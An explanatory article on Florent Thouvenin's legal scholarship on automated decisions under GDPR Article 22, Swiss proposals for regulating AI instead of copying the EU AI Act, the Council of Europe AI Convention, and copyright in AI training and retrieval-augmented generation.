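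Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022), in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, asked whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right that people must invoke. They wrote that the choice has far-reaching consequences on both sides and that few scholars had analysed all the arguments. The article's wording and its position in the chapter on individual rights favour reading it as a right. In his commentary *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, the lawyer Thomas Helbing gives the main counter-argument, which is that if the article were only a right, companies could count on people not knowing about it or not enforcing it. Data protection authorities also read the article as a prohibition, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*, which covers more than 70 judgments and decisions.

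Suppose a bank's software rejects a loan application and no employee looks at it.

| Situation | Prohibition | Right to invoke |
|---|---|---|
| The bank wants to introduce the software | It needs an exception first | It may go ahead if it follows the GDPR's other rules |
| No exception applies and the applicant does nothing | The refusal is unlawful | The refusal stands |
| No exception applies and the applicant objects | The refusal was unlawful from the start | An employee must decide the case |
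| The bank relies on a contract or consent | The applicant can demand human review | The applicant can demand human review |

The readings of Article 22 differ most in their effect on applicants who do not invoke it. If Thouvenin is right that people seldom use their data protection rights, nearly all applicants will be in this group, and Article 22 would change little for them unless it is a prohibition.

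The EU Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a negative score. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could say that it only calculates the score, and the lender could say that it only reads the result. In its reasoning, the court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person invokes it. The referring court had not asked about this directly, but the statement leaves little room for reading the article as a right that the person must invoke.

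In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU Court of Justice ruled that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A rejected applicant can therefore ask which data were used and how. Swiss law allows automated decisions, but a company must tell people about them and, on request, hear their view and have a human review the result. These duties do not apply if the person explicitly consented to the automated decision or receives a contract on the terms they asked for.

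## Rules for AI in Switzerland and copyright in AI training

Thouvenin's work on artificial intelligence grew out of his work on automated decisions, on which he had published since 2018. In January 2021 he, Melinda Lohmann and Nadja Braun Binder, a professor of public law in Basel, wrote in the NZZ that Switzerland needed rules for the use of AI. That June they and three colleagues published an article on where Swiss law had to change.

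In November 2021 the DSI published a position paper on a legal framework for AI. Thouvenin lists fifteen co-authors, including Braun Binder, his ITSL and DSI colleague Abraham Bernstein, the computational linguist Lena Jäger and Matthias Spielkamp, a founder of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. The file name on the ITSL's website refers to a DSI "strategy lab" of that year, so the paper probably came from a joint workshop. Thouvenin still cites it in 2026 for the positions that the law should not regulate AI as a technology and that people should be able to tell when they are dealing with an AI system.

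The Comprehensible Algorithms project had begun that July and ran until June 2024, funded by the Mercator Foundation Switzerland. Thouvenin and Braun Binder worked on it with Stephanie Volz, the ITSL's managing director, and Liliane Obrecht, who became a doctoral student in Basel. According to ITSL's *Comprehensible Algorithms*, the team planned to draft legal norms that parliament could adopt and to find better readings of existing law. The plan included two workshops with researchers from other disciplines and a series of dialogues with authorities, companies, developers and civil society. The project focused especially on public administration and the media, including social media platforms and search engines.

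The project description lists five problems: lack of transparency, risks to privacy, discrimination, manipulation and liability. Seven white papers followed, none of them devoted to liability. Four deal with the first four problems, two with transparency in public administration, and one, published a year after the project ended, with copyright.

### Why not copy the EU AI Act?

In *Ein Rechtsrahmen für den Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz (KI) in der Schweiz*, Thouvenin and Volz (2024) compare two options for Switzerland: voluntarily adopting the EU AI Act, or applying existing Swiss laws and amending them where they fall short. They favour the second.

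The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work. It classes others as high-risk, including software that filters job applications. High-risk systems require risk management, good data, logs, technical documentation and effective human supervision, and the manufacturer must assess whether the system meets the requirements. Fines for breaching these requirements can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act imposes only transparency duties on chatbots and other limited-risk systems.

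Thouvenin and Volz object mainly that these duties depend on the technology used. A technology-neutral law would treat an unfair rejection the same way whether a person or a machine made it. They also think it is risky to regulate AI at an early stage, and point out that the EU had to rework an advanced draft after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Compliance is expensive, which helps large providers that can afford the work and the fines. A company can also meet every requirement of the Act and still discriminate against, manipulate or injure people, and the Act gives the people harmed no claim to damages.

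Thouvenin and Volz explain the EU's choice to regulate AI as a technology partly by its limited powers. The EU has little say over education or law enforcement, but regulating AI lets it influence how schools and police use the technology. The Commission also wanted to set a global standard, as it had done for data protection. Neither reason applies to Switzerland. Copying the AI Act could make exports to the EU easier, but only if both sides extended their agreement on recognising each other's product assessments to AI, which Thouvenin and Volz considered unlikely. Swiss companies that offer AI systems in the EU must follow the Act anyway.

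The point about discrimination is weaker than it looks, because Thouvenin and Volz trace much of the discrimination to unbalanced training data, and the Act's rules on data quality apply at that stage, before anyone is harmed. Their own approach works mostly after the harm is done and often requires a victim to complain, although Thouvenin had stressed that people seldom use their data protection rights.

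### One job application under his proposals

Thouvenin's proposals up to March 2026, several of them written with Volz, differ in how much they would change.

| Problem | Proposal | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| People who do not know they are dealing with a machine | Make machines recognisable | Amendment to the Data Protection Act |
| Automated decisions | Extend the duty to inform | Amendment to the Data Protection Act |
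| Personal data in AI training | Allow it expressly, with a condition | Amendment, mainly for clarity |
| Recommendation systems and political deepfakes | Duties for large platforms | New rules in a planned platform act |
| Discrimination by companies | Three alternatives | New act, amendment or existing law |
| Manipulation | Apply unfair competition law and the right of personality | Mainly existing law |
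| Liability | Apply the rules on damages and evidence | Mainly existing law |

An invented case shows what they would mean in practice. An employer receives 900 applications for a sales job. Software trained on earlier applications scores them. A recruiter reads the thirty with the highest scores and confirms the rejection of the rest with one click.

Suppose hiring software marks down applicants who went to school abroad. The criterion looks neutral but correlates with origin, so it can lead to proxy discrimination. Software repeats such a mistake for every vacancy, although it is easier to test and correct than a prejudiced recruiter. The Swiss constitution's general ban on discrimination binds only the state. Private companies are subject to isolated rules, mainly on gender and disability, so applicants rejected because of their sex have better legal protection than those rejected because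 of their origin.

Thouvenin and Volz offer three ways to close this gap. Parliament could pass a general equal treatment act that allows for justifications and sets a threshold for minor cases. It could instead add to the Data Protection Act a principle that processing personal data must not lead to discrimination, which would be simpler and would put an existing authority in charge. Or courts could treat discrimination as a violation of the right of personality in the Civil Code, which would need no new law. Thouvenin and Volz list the advantages of the second option but do not commit to it.

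Thouvenin returned to the subject in *Schutz vor algorithmischer Diskriminierung* (2025), a legal opinion written with Braun Binder, Volz and Obrecht for the federal commissions on women's issues (EKF) and against racism (EKR). The commissions base most of their recommendations on it. Braun Binder told Swissinfo that there was "no legal vacuum", although the outlet also reported that she saw obvious gaps.

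A job applicant may never learn that software rejected her. Swiss companies must disclose such a decision only if it rests exclusively on automated processing, and a recruiter's click to confirm the rejection may be enough to avoid this duty. People tend to accept what a machine suggests, especially when they are short of time or would have to justify a different decision. In their 2024 article, Thouvenin and Volz therefore suggested deleting the word "exclusively". Their white paper *Transparenz* (2024) refers to "largely" automated decisions.

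In *Ein Rechtsrahmen für KI in der Schweiz*, Thouvenin (2026) now thinks it would go too far to cover all "partly automated" decisions, since machines already contribute to most decisions in companies. He lists his own 2020 article with Alfred Früh among the works that had asked for such coverage. He would replace "exclusively" with "essentially". The duty would then cover the 870 rejections, because the recruiter only signed them off, but probably not her choice among the remaining thirty.

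The employer could give the information in its general privacy policy. The applicant could then ask, free of charge, whether software had essentially decided her case, which of her data it used and by what logic. For AI systems, Thouvenin and Volz would include the goals set for the system, the categories of training data and the rough weight of her own data, but not the algorithms. Thouvenin would let her state her view and demand human review only after asking for this information. Present law does not require her to ask first, so his proposal would make the remedy harder to reach, although it would cover more decisions. He also doubts the purpose of the whole rule, because a private employer does not have to give reasons when a person decides.

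Under Thouvenin's proposal, a job applicant interviewed by a chatbot should be able to recognise it as a machine. Often the design makes this clear, for example when the chatbot introduces itself as one. Thouvenin would require an explicit notice only where the design does not make it clear. The duty would also apply to machines that process no personal data, such as a robot waiter, though he admits that this fits poorly in a data protection statute.

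The employer collected earlier applicants' data to fill other vacancies, so using them for training will often conflict with the principle that data serve only the purpose for which they were collected. Thouvenin thinks the employer's overriding interest justifies this in most cases, because training a model has no consequences for the people in the data. He would add AI training to the Act's list of such interests, provided the developer has taken adequate measures to stop anyone from extracting the personal data from the model. But "no consequences" is too strong, because the leak this condition is meant to prevent would affect the earlier applicants.

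Manipulation matters less in this case. Thouvenin and Volz write that the right of personality and the general clause of the Unfair Competition Act (UWG), the central statute in Thouvenin's doctoral thesis, can already apply to harms from AI. They leave the details to a separate white paper, but add that a victim can often prove manipulation from the system's output alone.

Liability is harder for the applicant to establish. To claim damages, she must prove a loss, unlawful conduct and a causal link between them, and without a contract she must usually prove fault as well. This is difficult because she cannot see why the software gave her a low score. Thouvenin and Volz point out that Swiss courts can accept a predominant probability as proof of causation and can order the other side to produce documents. Strict liability, for example for defective products, requires no proof of fault. Thouvenin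 and Volz also support making collective actions easier. An equal treatment act could require the applicant only to make discrimination plausible, and the employer would then have to justify its decision.

They see no need for the additional disclosure duties that the EU was planning, or for the AI Act's documentation duties. Companies should generally decide for themselves which records to keep, with special rules for fields such as medical devices. But a court can only order an employer to hand over documents that exist. A reversed burden of proof would give employers a reason to keep records, so the choice between the three solutions for discrimination also affects record-keeping.

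### The AI Convention

The AI Convention of the Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the EU, leaves states much more freedom than the EU's AI Act. On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council, the Swiss government, decided to ratify the Convention and make the necessary changes to Swiss law. It wants to make these changes sector by sector where possible, with general rules only in central areas that affect fundamental rights, such as data protection. Federal Councillor Albert Rösti signed the Convention in March 2025. Thouvenin agrees with the government's decision not to regulate AI as a technology.

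He reads the Convention as requiring very little of private companies. Its purpose is to keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In Switzerland, fundamental rights do not in principle bind private persons, and only the state has to guarantee the rule of law. The requirements for companies are therefore limited to the few rights that apply directly between private persons, probably only equal pay for women and men, and to activities that affect how democracy works. He thinks such activities mainly involve the media and large communication platforms.

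On this reading, the Convention would apply to the employer's software if it set salaries, but hardly at all if it rejected applicants. This is open to doubt, because the Convention obliges states to address the risks of private AI use, and a state can have a duty to protect people from companies that are not themselves bound by fundamental rights. Thouvenin expects parliament to consider equality and privacy when it implements the Convention, but as a guide to how it should write the rules, not as a reason to write more of them. His proposals for job applicants therefore go beyond what he thinks the Convention requires of Switzerland.

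Thouvenin does see a duty for platforms. A preliminary draft of a federal act on communication platforms and search engines, published in October 2025, would make large services disclose the main criteria behind their recommendations and how those criteria are weighted. Thouvenin considers this sufficient for recommendation systems. He would add a duty to label inauthentic content that is politically or socially relevant, such as a video of a politician saying something she never said. Platforms would have to require users to label such content and would have to check content when someone reports it, but they would not have to search for it.

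He rejects a general duty to label AI-generated content. He argues that most people no longer assume a person alone made a picture or text, and that most content now comes from people and machines together, so nobody could say where the duty begins. He can imagine that people who work without AI will voluntarily label what they make, as sellers of handmade goods do. In 2024 he and Volz also objected that anyone who wants to deceive with a deepfake will not label it. His platform rule partly meets this objection, because other users can report the video.

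The government gave its departments until the end of 2026 to prepare a draft law covering transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision. The draft goes to public consultation before a bill goes to parliament, so in December 2026 Switzerland still has no statute implementing the Convention, and the general laws apply to AI.

Some civil society groups want broader rules. AlgorithmWatch CH (2024) called for statutory measures as part of a wider framework that would prevent harm and promote responsible supply chains, sustainable development of AI and a fair market. An approach that starts from harm to a particular person would do little for supply chains or sustainability. Digitale Gesellschaft, at whose festival Thouvenin had spoken in 2022, also called for broader rules in March 2026.

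In his article of 30 March 2026, Thouvenin mentions neither group by name, but he responds to the demand that companies explain how their AI systems work, which he attributes mainly to developers, academics and NGOs. A general duty to explain this would restrict economic freedom and the protection of trade secrets, and he doubts that it could be proportionate. He is open to such duties where they protect a specific public interest, for instance in medical devices, self-driving vehicles or critical infrastructure.

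### Copyright in AI training

Thouvenin wants a new copyright rule specifically for AI. This and his proposal on personal data in training show that he accepts rules about a particular technology when they permit its use and give legal certainty.

Whether training involves copying depends partly on what happens technically. Thouvenin, Jäger and colleagues (2026), in *Training von KI-Modellen und Urheberrecht*, explain the process before they turn to the law. A neural network contains a large set of numbers, called weights, which are random at the start. To train a language model, developers typically hide part of a text and let the model predict it. An error function measures the difference between the prediction and the original. The computer then works out how the error would change with each weight and adjusts the weights accordingly:

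*new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error*

After many repetitions, the model can write sentences that follow the patterns of the language but do not appear in the training data. Image models learn in a similar way, by restoring pictures that developers have covered with random noise.

In *Urheberrecht*, Thouvenin (2025) has no doubt that AI developers copy works when they store them in a database, as they usually do. He sees good reasons to deny that the training itself involves copying, because copyright in principle covers copies that people read, view or hear, while training extracts patterns. A suitable prompt can sometimes make a model produce a work almost word for word, but in his view the model generates the work again and does not retrieve a stored copy. A rights holder could reply that the result is the same. Thouvenin treats infringing output as a separate question,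 and even close similarity infringes copyright only if the system used the earlier work.

Existing Swiss law offers no convincing solution for the stored copies. If developers need permission from every rights holder, the cost of negotiating could prevent much AI development, and rights holders can rarely prove that a developer used their works. The exception for scientific research includes commercial research, but it is doubtful whether it extends to building a commercial model, and it gives rights holders no payment. Under an extended collective licence, a collecting society could license the use of published works for payment, and rights holders could opt out. But each such licence goes to one particular company, so it cannot solve the problem for all developers.

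Thouvenin therefore proposes a new exception in the Copyright Act. The options affect a blogger and a newspaper publisher differently.

| Rule | Blogger | Newspaper publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Free use | No payment and no say | No payment and no say |
| Free use with opt-out | Can forbid the use, but will hardly get a paid licence | Can opt out and sell a licence |
| Statutory licence | Tiny payment through a collecting society | Payment, but no licence deals of its own |
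| Statutory licence with opt-out | Tiny payment, or can forbid the use | Payment, or can opt out and sell a licence |

Free use with an opt-out would match EU law, which lets rights holders exclude their works from text and data mining through a machine-readable reservation. Like a statutory licence, it would also greatly reduce transaction costs. Its weakness is that most authors could only tolerate or forbid the use, because negotiating with each of them would cost more than the licence is worth. They would also need a right to find out whether a developer had respected their choice.

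In his 2025 white paper, Thouvenin leans towards the last option, a statutory licence with an opt-out. He calls it comparatively complex but thinks it could balance the interests of everyone involved. He is cautious about this, and elsewhere in the paper he recommends a new exception "possibly" combined with an opt-out. The 2026 article again examines free use with an opt-out, a statutory licence and the combination of the two, but has no separate heading for free use without an opt-out.

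The finished model has weak protection. Its program code can be a copyright work, but its weights, usually the most valuable part, are unprotected because they are only numbers. Output from a simple prompt is also unprotected, because Swiss copyright requires a human creation. But a person who uses AI as a tool to express a sufficiently definite design they already have in mind can own copyright in the result.

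### Systems that look up texts before they answer

Many chatbots now supplement what they learned in training with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system looks up texts and then uses them to write its answer. Thouvenin covered RAG in the white paper and devoted two articles to it, one in *sic!* in 2025 and one in the German copyright journal ZUM in 2026.

He divides the process into five steps. The texts are in a company's database or on the internet. The model turns the user's question into a search query, the system finds the relevant passages, and it adds them to the user's prompt. The model then writes an answer in its own wording, with content from the texts. The system therefore uses a particular work for a particular answer, and this use is much easier to identify than the influence of one work on a model's weights.

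Swiss law exempts temporary technical copies, such as those made when data travel through a network. Thouvenin does not think this exemption covers RAG, because the copies have economic value of their own. Someone who asks a chatbot for today's news may no longer read the newspaper the answer came from.

The exceptions for private and internal use help more. A company may store works in its database for internal information and let a chatbot search them, but it may not copy all or nearly all of a work that is available commercially. The same limit applies when a private person uses ChatGPT, because OpenAI then makes the copies as a third party. Someone who asks a chatbot to fetch a complete article therefore has less freedom than someone who downloads it personally under the private-use rule. Thouvenin's case against website blocking relied on that rule.
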